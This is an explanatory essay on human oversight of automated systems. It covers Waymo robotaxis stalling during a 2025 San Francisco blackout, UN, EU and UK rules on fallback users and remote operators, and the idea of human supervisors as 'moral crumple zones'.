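On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that at one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Videos showed Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

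Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. Its engineers had designed the cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. With lights out across nearly a third of the city, many cars sent requests at once, which created a backlog. The delayed answers added to the congestion.

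Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, and says they worked in smaller outages. It reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but not how many requests they made, how long they waited or how many got stuck. The figure therefore shows only that the cars could often handle a dark signal. As congestion grew and the city urged people to stay at home, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

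The cars could handle any one of the junctions. The company had planned for one car at one dark traffic signal, but had not anticipated so many cars requesting the same help at once. A human driver in each car would have avoided this problem, because each driver could have assessed their own junction.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". Chow's rule gives some support for this. If the penalty for asking a human is 2 when the answer comes quickly but 10 when the car must wait a long time in a junction, the chance of error at which the car should ask rises from 2 to 10 per cent. A car should therefore ask less often when the queue for human help is long.

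The danger is that the cars then depend most on their own software during a disaster, when it may perform worst. After an earthquake, the lights might be out and the road cracked or full of people. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Such a test would have to include the remote staff, since a simulated earthquake with only one car would not show whether cars would have to queue for help.

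### What the law requires of people

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One sets out a common technical framework that each country may turn into its own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, stresses that the framework doesn't automatically change American law.

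The other text, UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, but it is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July 2026, it counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

The rules separate driving features that need a "fallback user", who must take control on request, from those that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the car must check that the fallback user is ready before transferring control. If that person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

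Officials are also drafting guidance that would require the system to have ways to detect and respond to instructions from police and other "road safety agents", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Carmakers could meet this requirement by having the system hand control to the fallback user, by using remote staff or by letting the officer drive the car. The software would not have to obey every instruction by itself, but it would still have to detect that somebody is giving one.

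The EU regulates fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). If a manufacturer's safety plan relies on a remote operator, the car must give that person a view of its interior and surroundings, as Kröger and Brettin explain. The regulation leaves the takeover procedure to the manufacturer's manual.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule it and stop the system safely. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and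 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded in their joint report *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that a person in the driver's seat must respond to a "transition demand", the car's request to take control. Without one, the person need not respond even to a problem that a driver watching the road would see. Under SAE's stricter standard, a level 3 user should react to an obvious mechanical failure without a request.

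The Law Commissions' position follows from the research on monitoring. If the law lets people stop watching the road, it can't sensibly rely on them to notice what the car has missed. The maker then has to ensure that the car detects the problem or copes without help. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, similarly says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

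### In charge, or only to blame

There is a good case for keeping a person in charge of dangerous systems. People can weigh the consequences of two possible mistakes, as Petrov did, even when no instruction covers the situation. Their mistakes vary more than those of a fleet running the same software. A person with real authority can also answer for a decision afterwards. Cummings concluded in 2021 that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems "without significant human oversight".

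In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having only limited control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447.

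The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had given her a monitoring task that people are known to do badly, and its software gave her no useful warning. But she was also looking at her phone, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had time to respond. She had some control, so her position only partly explains her share of the blame.

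The argument is stronger against supervisors who have no such chance. If a bank employee must approve 120 automated loan decisions an hour, they have 30 seconds for each. That is too little time to read a file, so they will approve nearly all of them. The bank can then say that a human made every decision, and the employee's name will be on any unfair refusal. Removing this person might even be safer, because the bank would then have to show that the software works without them.

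An employer can test whether a supervisor catches errors by planting some. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. If the loan supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the check is useful. If the supervisor catches only 2, more training may help, but a lighter workload or the power to delay a decision may help more.

Remote assistants could become moral crumple zones too. An assistant may approve a manoeuvre after watching a few seconds of video, while hundreds of other cars wait, and the car may then hit someone. The UN rules require cars to store data about safety-related events. To tell whether the assistant was careless or overloaded, investigators would also need to know what was on the screen and how many cars were waiting.
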